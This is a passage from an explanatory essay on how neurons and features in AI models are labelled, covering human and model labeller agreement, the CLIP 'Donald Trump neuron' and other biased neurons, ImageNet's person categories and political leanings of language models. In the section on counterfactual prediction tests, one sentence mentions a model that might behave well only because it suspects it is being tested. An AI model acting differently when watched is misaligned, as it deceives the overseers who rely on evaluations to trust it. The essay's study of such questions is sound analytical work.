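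Its detailed results for one layer are less favourable. They cover 100 features from each of GPT-4's five groups. People chose the same group as GPT-4 for 393 of the 500, which is a disagreement rate of 21 per cent and a kappa of about 0.73. They moved 38 of the 400 features that GPT-4 had placed in the four named groups to "other", which was meant for features without a consistent pattern, so GPT-4 had apparently found patterns in these features that people did not.

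In an appendix on labelling bias, Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, sort 200 of the features again with the same prompt. Its agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.84. They also changed up to 20 per cent of the labels at random, which weakened their main result but left it statistically significant.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that neither check can rule out a blind spot that the models share. Like people with the same training, two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Random errors, such as those the researchers introduced, have no consistent direction, so they mostly make a result less clear. A shared tendency pushes many labels the same way and can create a result that isn't there. The political leanings of language models could be one such tendency.

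Models also disagree when the judgement is less clear-cut. In *From Input to Output*, GPT-5.6 Sol re-judged evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged. The two models agreed on 87.1 per cent of decisions about whether an output description passed, but only 80.4 per cent of decisions about the link between input and output. The researchers' choice of judge therefore changed about one in five decisions about that link. Two human researchers agreed with DeepSeek's pass decisions more often, 95.0 and 92.5 per cent of the time, but they rated a separate sample of only 40 features.

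### Do labelled features help predict behaviour?

People want labels partly to understand why a model behaves as it does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help with this. They looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and then changed the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B described a function called "randomNum(max, min)" and got the range of its results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

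From thousands of such experiments, they built a prediction test. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main version, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt. It then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the change had moved the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had moved it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

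- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen position together with their machine-written labels
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in words.

None of the tools helped a predictor do better than one that only read the conversation. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and searching for better prompts and settings did not change it. The study did not cover feature visualisation, image networks or tools that alter activations, so it is not direct evidence about optimised pictures.

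It also does not show that the labels were wrong. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the conversation given to the predictor already contained both. The missing information was the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's output included for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. The tools sometimes helped, but sometimes missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. An accurate list of what is active in a model can therefore fail to explain why the model did something.

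In their post about the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers describe the test as a proxy. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone with access to the model could have found the answer by running the changed prompt. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers calls the test fair but expects the tools to be most useful where such an experiment is difficult, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. That may be right, but a wrong label would also be hardest to notice in those cases. In the post, the researchers advise readers to treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most.

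### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automatic labels is scale. A person who spent five minutes on each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would need 25,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Labelling every neuron also leaves less room to choose which ones to show, as does publishing a full catalogue of pictures. But thorough automatic labelling still takes a lot of computation. The program in *From Input to Output* processes about 760,000 tokens per feature, so labelling all of the roughly 16,000 features in one of the autoencoders it was tested on would take about 12 billion tokens.

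Automatic labelling is also easier to repeat. Another team can run the same prompt on the same examples, or change one word of the prompt and see which labels change, whereas a human labeller can't see the examples for the first time again. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as judge, their ranking of five training methods stayed the same. But both models belong to OpenAI, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a proprietary judge makes their results harder to reproduce.

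A program can score each label, and critics can then test those scores. OpenAI attached a score to every label and described how it calculated them, so Huang and colleagues could show that labels scoring above 0.8 were often wrong. A researcher who looks at a few pictures and writes "dog head" can be wrong just as often, but usually leaves no score to check.

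## What did the "Donald Trump neuron" show about political bias?

In the best-known political case, people labelled the neurons by hand. In March 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP has a neuron for Donald Trump whose activation falls below zero for images connected with black and gay rights. This could suggest that the model had absorbed a political opinion, or that the researchers had read one into it. Their article is weak evidence for either interpretation, but it contains better evidence of bias in much less famous neurons.

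Bias in the model, in the labels and in the choice of neurons to show each calls for its own kind of evidence:

- For the model: activations or outputs that show a prejudiced association, whatever name anyone gives the neuron.
- For the labels: another reasonable name that fits the same activations.
- For the choice of neurons: a comparison with the ones the researchers left out.

### How the researchers studied the neuron

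News photo captions often name the people pictured, so recognising public figures helps CLIP match pictures with text. Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer on the image side of four CLIP models. These models represent most of the people they recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a dedicated neuron in every model.

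The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to "Make America Great Again" hats and references to "The Wall". It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

The researchers wanted to see the neuron's whole range, not just its strongest examples, so they divided the range from lowest to highest activation into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each, about 650 in total. Strong activations are so rare that filling the end intervals of such a chart required checking millions of images. A labeller then chose categories that seemed to stand out and sorted the images into them by hand.

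More than 90 per cent of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, which supports the label for the strongest activations. But Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of chart can easily miss pictures of Trump that activate the neuron only weakly.

A second chart shows the neuron's median activation for photos of various people. The researchers searched Google Images for each person "giving a speech at a microphone" and removed pictures without a clear view of the face. The chart lists Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent in 2016, next to Steve Bannon and nearer to Trump than Steve Jobs or Jeff Bezos. A measure of political approval would be unlikely to put her there. The researchers interpret the response as following how closely people associate someone with Trump.

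### The images below zero

At the bottom of the range, the researchers found musicians such as Eminem and Nicki Minaj, video games such as Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr, and rainbow flags. The category they named "black / LGBT" contained only four images. If half of all images gave the neuron a negative activation, four random images would all be negative one time in sixteen.

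Goh and colleagues therefore ran a further test, taking the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and "gay rights" without looking at the activations first. These images gave activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King were at −4 or lower, while a more general image of several black teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5.

It is hard to say how unusual such values are. The researchers note that activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution. An activation of −4 or lower would occur about once in 30,000 images under a normal distribution, but about once in 570 under, for example, a symmetrical distribution with exponential tails. The negative values are also small next to the positive ones, which go beyond 30.

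The follow-up makes the pattern considerably more credible because search terms, not a labeller, decided which images belonged to the category. But the top results for one search term tend to resemble each other, so twenty images may show only a few distinct flags, fists and portraits. The follow-up also lacked comparison searches, such as "gun rights", "women's rights" or "protest march", which would have shown whether the neuron separates Trump from just these two causes, from political campaigns generally, or from a much wider range of subjects that includes Fortnite.

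### Who chose the categories, and what could they see?

The labeller chose the categories after looking at the images. According to the article's appendix, the researchers' hypothesis about the neuron informed this choice, so the labeller knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. Someone who expects a Trump neuron will readily notice political themes. The category "black / LGBT" combines two groups, and a labeller with a different hypothesis might have put a portrait of King under "historical figures" and a rainbow flag under "flags".

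The same appendix describes a blind procedure, in which the labeller sorts the images without seeing how strongly each one activates the neuron. The captions of two similar charts for other neurons repeat this, but the caption of the Trump chart only refers to the appendix. Elsewhere the researchers write that, while labelling, they were surprised that images related to black and gay rights "consistently caused strong negative activations", which a labeller who couldn't see the activations could not have noticed.

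The explanation may be innocent. The researchers may have looked at the results between batches, one person may have sorted the images while another watched the activations, or they may have used "labelling" loosely for the whole stage of work. The article doesn't say which. Knowing the activations would make little difference at the top of the range, because almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows Trump. It matters more at the bottom, where a labeller who knew that certain images shared a low activation might look for a reason and find a political one. This is another reason the twenty search results are better evidence.

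The list of author contributions credits Nick Cammarata with all three charts of this kind and with labelling more than 1,500 images, and mentions no second labeller. Without one, nobody can measure agreement between labellers with a kappa score or learn which categories another person would have defined differently.

### Why a negative activation is not an opinion

Some of the weights in a neuron's weighted sum are negative, which means that the presence of one pattern counts against whatever the neuron detects. Suppose, to simplify, that a neuron adds 3 for Trump's face and 2 for a campaign hat, and subtracts 2 for a rainbow flag:

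| Picture | Weighted sum | After negative values become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Face and hat | 5 | 5 |
| Face alone | 3 | 3 |
| Face and rainbow flag | 1 | 1 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 |
| Rainbow flag alone | −2 | 0 |

Training could produce such a weight just because few captions of pictures with rainbow flags mention Trump. The flag is then evidence that the caption is not about Trump. The same reasoning applies to the weight for Fortnite, which few people would interpret as bias against video games.

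Other neurons show the same behaviour on subjects with no obvious politics. Goh and colleagues describe a "mental illness" neuron with its strongest negative activations for exercise, sports and music events. They suggest that the images that most inhibit a neuron often look, in a very abstract way, like its opposite. But "opposite" is also a human interpretation, because someone has to decide that sports are the opposite of mental illness.

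The last column of the table matters because the negative values in the article come from before the cutoff that replaces them with zero. After the cutoff, this neuron passes on zero for both a rainbow flag and an empty street, so the rest of the network cannot use the difference between them.

The negative weight can still have an effect when a picture shows both Trump's face and a rainbow flag. In the example, adding the flag lowers the activation from 3 to 1, which could make CLIP less likely to match the picture with a caption that names him. If so, the model would make more mistakes about, for example, gay supporters at a Trump rally. That would be a real bias, and researchers could test for it by adding and removing flags in otherwise identical pictures. The association would come from what people photographed and wrote, and would not be a view about whether gay rights are good.

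### Associations the model learned

The evidence that the model is biased is stronger for religion and nationality. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron (number 1895) associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America. It also reported a neuron (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compared it with earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models. The company said such associations could cause "representational harm", such as the denigration of a group.

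A single neuron can mislead here, because neurons in CLIP sometimes join things that have only a superficial link. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which begin with the same letters. Goh and colleagues therefore checked the link between terrorism and Islam across the whole layer. They made images of printed words, passed them through CLIP and recorded all the activations for each word as a list of numbers. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity,

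cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Before comparing the lists, the researchers subtracted the average list for 10,000 English words, because every image showed black text on a white background, which made words seem more similar than their meanings were. For example, two words with opposite meanings might have the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the 10 comes from the black text and the second number from the word's meaning. Their cosine similarity would be 99/101, or about 0.98, but removing the shared (10, 0) would change it to −1. Without the subtraction, they got about 0.98 for "Terrorism" and "Muslim", and warned that this figure was inflated.

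With the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest value observed for any word that didn't contain "terror". The ranking is more informative than the number, since a similarity of 0.52 is hard to interpret on its own. The ranking also doesn't depend on what anyone calls the neuron, which makes this the article's best evidence for bias in the model. The evidence is limited because the test used printed words rather than photographs of people, and measured activations rather than decisions.

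*MultiModal Bias* (2023) found a similar association by testing CLIP's outputs, without using neuron labels. It had the model match pictures representing various groups with lists of positive and negative words, and the words most associated with Islam and Judaism included "terrorist" and "extremist".

Goh and colleagues gave no figure like the 0.52 for immigration and Latin America, so that claim rests on their inspection of the neuron. The gorilla neuron is even harder to interpret. It could reflect a learned association, a crude visual similarity, or the kind of accidental sharing that makes one neuron respond to both cats and cars. How to fix the model depends on which of these it is, but all three could lead to the same offensive mistake if later layers fail to separate the two things the neuron responds to.

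The researchers also looked at which neurons help CLIP match a picture with a statement about a feeling, such as "I feel accepted". The LGBT neuron contributed to "accepted", a neuron for overweight people to "confident", and one for Asian culture to "pressured". For each emotion they displayed, they took the neuron that contributed most, raised its activation on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This links the associations to the model's behaviour more closely than a list of top images does. The associations don't all lean the same way politically, since "accepted" is a favourable word to connect with gay people.

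Some of the bias reflects a national viewpoint. Goh and colleagues called certain links "Americentric or even racist". When they combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the combination responded strongly to Pepe the frog, a cartoon that white nationalists in the United States adopted as a symbol. They doubted that Russians would see the frog as a symbol of Russia, and thought the model had learned how Americans see the country.

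### Names the researchers chose

The article probably uses several names for the same neuron. In one passage, the neuron that responds to Latin America is an "immigration" neuron. In another, an "illegal immigration" neuron selects for Latin American countries, and the introduction mentions an "Immigration"/"Mexico" neuron. If these are all the same unit, its activations are identical under each name, but how hostile the association seems would depend on which name a reader saw.

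The same thing happens with terrorism. OpenAI's announcement describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, while the article describes a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East, and also a "terrorism/Islam" neuron. The first wording suggests that the neuron represents a region and has acquired a prejudice about it, and the second that it represents a kind of violence and also fires for the region. Choosing between them would require knowing which images activate the neuron strongly and which only moderately, but the researchers didn't chart this for the neuron.

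The researchers had considerable freedom in naming a neuron, and that freedom has political consequences when the subject is sensitive. None of this shows that they favoured a political side.

The mid-sized CLIP model has three neurons for different parts of Africa. An early optimised picture for the South African one contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers learned was the title of a South African television drama. They examined one of the neurons in detail, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the subtleties of the other two.

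The text calls the closely studied neuron the East Africa neuron, but the chart's caption describes it as responding most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. The labeller sorted more than 400 images for this chart without seeing the activations. Strong activations were mostly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but the moderate ones, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A label based on the top images would have missed this apparent response to ethnicity, which matters most for racial bias.

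The neuron also had negative activations for handguns and military vehicles. The researchers pointed out that Ghana scores better than most African countries on the Global Peace Index, a ranking of how peaceful countries are, and suggested that "perhaps" CLIP had learned this. No experiment supports the idea, and it shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for a pattern.

### Neurons the researchers chose to show

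Goh and colleagues studied Trump in depth because he was the only person with a neuron in all the models. They made no matching chart for another politician. A chart of the Obama neuron, which exists in some of the models, might have shown negative activations for Trump's campaign hats, or it might not. If it had, nobody would describe the result as hostility to one side. Without that comparison, readers can learn little from the Trump chart about whether CLIP treats the political left and right differently.

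Selecting individual neurons also leaves out concepts that the model represents through combinations of neurons. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. A politician without a neuron may therefore be represented as well as one who has one. Similarly, the researchers estimated that about 4 per cent of the model's regional neurons represent Africa, which has about 15 per cent of the world's population, but they warned against concluding that the model cannot represent individual African countries.

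OpenAI's three troubling neurons are the opposite kind of selection, because the company presented them as a warning. It said that many other associations appeared benign. The layer has about 2,560 neurons, but no one reported how many were checked for prejudice, so three examples cannot show whether such neurons are rare or common. OpenAI published pictures and top images for every neuron in this model, so others can make their own selection. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) picked out neuron 1543, which responds to pornographic images, as an indirect glimpse of training data that outsiders cannot examine.

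### The researchers' defence

Goh and colleagues anticipated the complaint that publishing such associations lends them support. They stated that their discussion was "descriptive and frank" about what the model had learned from the internet, and did not endorse the associations or the public figures involved. This is a fair reply to the charge that they approved of what they found, but it doesn't address the complaint that a description may be inaccurate or its wording loaded.

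They also argued that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. CLIP has a "toxic" neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, expanded on this a few weeks later in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He preferred models that understand offensive material and respond to it appropriately, and compared this with teaching children about racism. He was more worried that CLIP has neurons for nearly every characteristic that American law protects from discrimination, including some that researchers seldom check for bias, such as pregnancy and parenthood.

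Goh and colleagues explained the Trump neuron by pointing to the training data, which OpenAI collected in 2019. They thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton as well. In their view, someone is more likely to get a neuron if they appear often in the data and if people react to them intensely, although chance also plays a part.

This explanation is plausible and doesn't require anyone to have a political preference. But the researchers didn't count how often each politician appeared in the data, and their results for countries show that frequency doesn't explain everything. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom. The researchers suspected that a neuron for Europe can cover the UK, whereas Australia doesn't belong to a similar larger group. Training the same model on pictures from several different years would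 test the frequency explanation directly.

### What the press reported

The first reports, in March 2021, were about the brain and prejudice, with little about Trump. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* opened by comparing the AI neuron to human neurons that respond to one concept. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* mentioned bias only in general terms and named no political or religious neuron.

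In the *Fortune* article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) described the neurons for the Middle East, immigration and gorillas, but did not mention the Trump neuron. He quoted Goh as seeing "a lot of stereotyping in the model". He also reported that CLIP seemed to have no neuron for "city" or "California", although OpenAI had said only that San Francisco didn't break down neatly into concepts like those.

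Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that a relatively small number of extra training examples could correct such biases. But OpenAI's announcement said that the associations would probably remain in the system even after fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Kahn reports both claims in his article without noting that they conflict, and neither came with an experiment to support it.

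Three and a half years later, Olah, by then at Anthropic, recalled the neuron in a November 2024 interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He gave it as an example of the same features forming in different networks, saying that "every neural network we looked at" had a neuron for Trump, whereas only some had one for Obama or Clinton. He did not mention the negative activations or the biased neurons.

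His recollection is a little less precise than the article. In 2021 the researchers described neurons that responded weakly to Hillary Clinton and more strongly to other things, rather than a Clinton neuron. "Every neural network" meant several versions of CLIP. OpenAI built all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general tendency than agreement among unrelated systems would be.

The interview came out within a week of Trump's election victory, and news outlets picked up the remark. Fox Business' *AI developers discover 'Donald Trump neuron', expert says* presented the 2021 result as new and attributed it to large language models, although the neuron is in the image side of CLIP. It also took Olah's "Clinton" to mean former President Bill Clinton, but the 2021 article's remarks about CLIP concern Hillary Clinton. The Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently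 developing ‘Trump neurons’* (2024) correctly named CLIP and reported Olah's suggestion that heavy public interest in Trump might be the cause. However, the word "independently" in its headline overstates the finding, because the models all came from one company.

Some 2021 coverage described the prejudiced neurons without mentioning Trump, and some 2024 coverage did the reverse. Kahn, Axios, Fox Business and The Daily Dot all left out the images of black and gay rights, the part of the study that looks most like political bias and most needs context.

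## Do the labeller's politics change the labels?

The CLIP study leaves open whether labellers with different political views would choose different words or categories for a neuron if they saw the same evidence about it. One loaded label cannot confirm that they would, because labellers of every party might have chosen the same word.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether labellers' politics change how they label neurons or autoencoder features. Some studies already collect most of the data such a test would need. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described features in their own words and rated each feature's interpretability. A test would also have to record the labellers' politics and compare their descriptions. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the subjectivity of concept annotation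 as one reason people and programs may misidentify features. The rest of the evidence is indirect because it comes from related tasks.

### Which neurons leave room for disagreement

Most neurons respond to things that people have little reason to disagree about politically. An edge detector, for example, responds to a boundary between light and dark at a certain angle, and other neurons respond to curves, car wheels or plural nouns. Labellers may disagree over whether to label a neuron "fur" or "brown texture", but their politics seems unlikely to decide the choice.

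A labeller's politics can affect the label more when the examples show social groups, public figures or political disputes, because there are often rival words for them. A labeller who sees photographs of people at a border fence could write "migrants", "refugees" or "illegal immigration", and all three might predict the neuron's activations about equally well.

An average over a whole network could easily hide such differences. Suppose 100 of the roughly 2,560 neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer concern sensitive subjects. If two political groups differ by 24 percentage points in how often they choose a loaded word for those neurons, and not at all for the others, the average difference is only 0.9 points. A random sample of 50 neurons would contain about two of the sensitive ones, even though these are the neurons that newspapers write about.

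### What people find offensive

People's politics can affect how they label text. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. About 59 per cent of the participants were liberal and 29 per cent conservative. The table shows how conservatism correlated with the ratings.

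| Posts | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice against Black people | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearwords | 0.17 | not significant |

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts lower and the swearwords higher, so they were not simply more lenient. The correlation of −0.44 means political leaning accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation between people in their racism ratings (0.44²). A questionnaire on racist beliefs predicted these ratings better, with a correlation of −0.57, so the link with political leaning may partly reflect more specific beliefs.

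In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservatives again gave higher ratings to posts in African American English. For the prejudiced posts, Sap and colleagues still report an association between ratings and racist beliefs, but do not report one with political leaning. The largest political difference in the first study did not clearly reappear, perhaps because the second had far fewer participants.

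These results probably overstate how much a labeller's politics would affect neuron labels. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal reactions without defining offensiveness, and they acknowledge that detailed definitions might reduce the variation. A neuron's labeller instead has to describe what some examples have in common, but that description can easily include a judgement. Two people could agree completely about which posts activate a neuron, yet one could call it "racism" and the other "crude jokes".

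Programs trained on people's labels may reproduce the labellers' attitudes. Sap and colleagues compared participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. For the prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study. A labelling program such as MILAN, which was trained on people's descriptions of neurons, could reproduce attitudes in the same way.

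### When the labeller knows who is speaking

Labellers also use what they know about the people in the examples. In a 2018 experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people judge whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The researchers removed all party names, then added one at random to some statements. The Greens' name made a positive judgement 22 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made judgements more negative. The names of two centrist parties had no clear effect.

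Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements to four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The models changed their labels for the centrist parties as well. The Greens' name made a positive label about 46 points more likely in the same kind of statistical analysis as was used for people, but only 13.9 points more likely in a simpler analysis that does not account for differences between the statements. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both analyses found that the name made a positive label more likely.

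The experiment varied the evidence, not the labellers' politics. Using the party name isn't always a mistake. One statement promises "a modern and objective immigration policy", and knowing which party made the promise helps a labeller interpret it. But the experiment is one more reason to hide a neuron's existing name, such as "Donald Trump neuron", from the labeller.

### ImageNet's categories for people

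Politics can also enter through the list of available labels. The best-known dispute concerns ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. Crawford and Paglen argue in their 2019 essay *Excavating AI* that such a collection is political at every level, from the overall scheme to the categories and the individual labelled pictures. ImageNet had more than 2,800 categories for people, including "failure", "hypocrite" and "bad person". It had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. A doctored picture of Barack Obama in a Nazi uniform had the label "Bolshevik".

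Crawford and Paglen conclude that no one can build training data from an "apolitical" position, even by deleting offensive terms.

The workers who sorted the pictures had little say in the labels. ImageNet's makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. They searched the web for pictures of each category, then paid online workers to click on those that fitted. A worker could reject a picture of a man as an example of "failure", but could not suggest a different label, such as "man eating a sandwich".

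ImageNet's makers accepted much of the criticism. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of 2,832 categories as unsafe. Some were slurs, while others, such as "separatist", "crossover voter" and "theist", were merely "sensitive", meaning they could offend if misapplied. Crowdworkers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought a picture to mind, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. In a 2021 update, the ImageNet team announced it had removed 2,702 of the categories.

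Yang and colleagues said in a research post that they had begun this work in September 2018, a year before the essay. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could go. Yang and colleagues shared some of these doubts. They wrote that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and that even a "safe" category may be impossible or unethical to infer from a picture. They still thought the dataset worth repairing, whereas Crawford and Paglen regard all sorting and naming of pictures as a form of politics.

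The essay shows that a label list can contain absurd and insulting judgements about people. But it doesn't compare labellers with different politics, so it doesn't show whether they would have sorted the pictures differently. Similarly, a group with different views from the twelve students might have marked different words as sensitive.

The dispute matters less for feature visualisation than it might seem. Standard image classifiers learn the 1,000 categories from ImageNet's annual competition, and only three of these are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A program that takes neuron labels from this list therefore cannot label a person a "failure". Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* notes that researchers rarely used ImageNet's other categories for people.

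A label can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the person categories. One was "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. The classifier recognised this category with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent overall, but many of the training pictures showed ancient objects and no people. The output neuron labelled "ancient" may therefore mostly detect old artefacts.

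### Do language models lean to the left?

Language models now write many labels, so their political leanings matter too. Most studies place them left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study in which most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers on eleven political tests, and a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements on which every model came out left of centre. It objects that such tests were made for people and measure abstract opinions instead of practical work. This objection is weaker against a study described in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), in which texts that models wrote about debated issues were closer to the positions of US Democrats than to those of Republicans.

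The result also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to 46 policy questions with those from a survey of 60,000 American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side, but they looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges. The Grok models from xAI were the most conservative on average.

Even the scoring formula makes a difference. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of 66 models, calls political bias "instrument-dependent" in its subtitle. One of its instruments is Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The main formula squares the difference between a model's answer and a party's.

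Suppose a model answers two questions with 0 and 100, a centrist party answers 50 and 50, and a party at one extreme answers 0 and 0. The plain differences add up to 100 for both parties, but the squared differences add up to 5,000 for the centrist party and 10,000 for the other. Squaring makes the model look closer to the centre. When the researchers used plain differences, the general left-to-right pattern kept its direction for all 66 models, so the direction of a model's lean may be easier to establish than its size.

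### Does a model's leaning affect its labels?

A model with left-leaning opinions could still label political material fairly. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) argues that a fixed leaning can lead a labelling model to under-represent how some people read a text, but the evidence from actual labelling is mixed.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judge models with different political leanings: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude-3.7-Sonnet in between. The judges scored three texts, with positive scores for left-leaning content. The average score was 50.1 for a left-leaning text, −62.3 for a right-leaning one and 15.5 for a balanced one. The judges gave the balanced text almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 1.6, though they should have disagreed about it if each judge's own politics had determined its scores.

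The three judges may have agreed because they share a bias or because the text really did lean slightly left. The same doubt applies to earlier work, cited in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), in which GPT-4 labelled political stance more consistently than people did.

Comparisons with people can also miss a shared leaning. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), judge models and three human raters rated 100 texts on a left-right scale, and their average scores correlated at 0.63. The correlation would have been the same if the models had placed every text one point further left.

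Two other studies give little support to the idea of partisan labels. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses language models to judge whether other models treat countries in a conflict differently. Hiding the countries' names from the judges changed the scores only slightly. Party names had a strong effect in 2024, but both the task and the models were different. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as labellers, and all three softened strong political judgements towards neutral ones. If models also do this when labelling neurons, their labels will tend to be bland, and readers may not notice that anything is missing.

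### A neutral label that says little

For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo labelled it "references to political opinions or affiliations", which liberals and conservatives could probably both accept.

But they cannot tell from the label whether the feature responds to both sides equally. The same label would fit a feature that is active only for Republican opinions, or only for opinions the writer condemns. If the model did treat the two sides differently, the neutral label would hide it. The label may also be wrong that the feature is specifically about politics. The words the feature makes more likely include "views", "believe", "convictions" and "sympathies", which suit religious or personal beliefs just as well. A feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it, so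 these words don't refute the label, but they are a good reason to test the feature on non-political beliefs.

Instructions can encourage a neutral style. One sample label that Jin and colleagues gave their human labellers was "This neuron activates on text about government economic policy". People who imitate that example will probably write neutrally too, whatever their politics. This makes loaded words less likely, but may also discourage a labeller from writing that a feature responds only to attacks on government spending.

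### How to test the hypothesis

To test this directly, researchers could ask 50 liberals and 50 conservatives to label the same neurons from the same examples, including examples that activate the neurons weakly or moderately. About half the neurons would concern public figures, social groups or political disputes. The rest would be controls, such as edge detectors, which both groups should label similarly.

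The participants would label the neurons blind and in their own words. They would answer questions about their politics afterwards, as in the first study by Sap and colleagues, so that the questions could not influence the labels. The researchers would decide in advance which terms count as loaded, including terms typical of both the left and the right. People who did not know who wrote each label would then check the labels against that list.

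Suppose that, for the neuron with the border fence, 30 of the 50 people in one group choose a loaded term, compared with 18 of the 50 in the other. The shares are 60 and 36 per cent, a gap of 24 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is

0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) = 0.24 ± 0.19,

or about 5 to 43 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be small or very large. With about 180 people in each group, the margin would shrink from 19 points to 10.

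This calculation is for a single neuron. If the researchers tested 20 neurons and politics had no effect, they could still expect about one interval to exclude zero. They should therefore choose one main measure in advance, such as the average gap for the sensitive neurons minus the average gap for the controls. They should also treat each person's labels as related, since 50 people who label 20 neurons each do not provide 1,000 independent opinions.

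A gap between liberals' and conservatives' labels would not prove that politics caused it, because researchers cannot assign political views at random. The two groups may also differ in age, education or religion, so they should be as similar as possible in other respects. The researchers could then test how well each group's labels predict the activations on new images. Equal accuracy would mean that politics had changed only the tone, while a difference might mean that it had also made one group's labels less accurate.

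If the labeller is a language model, researchers can change its political leaning directly. *Ideology as a Problem* describes a way to adjust a model's final scores so that its answers match those of people with a particular ideology. Two versions of the same model, differing only in this adjustment, could then sort the same neurons into categories. People should decide which categories are loaded, because a language model's own bias might affect that decision. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) avoids a similar circularity by taking politicians' positions from their parties' ideologies instead of asking a language model to score them.

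## What can outsiders check when a release is closed?

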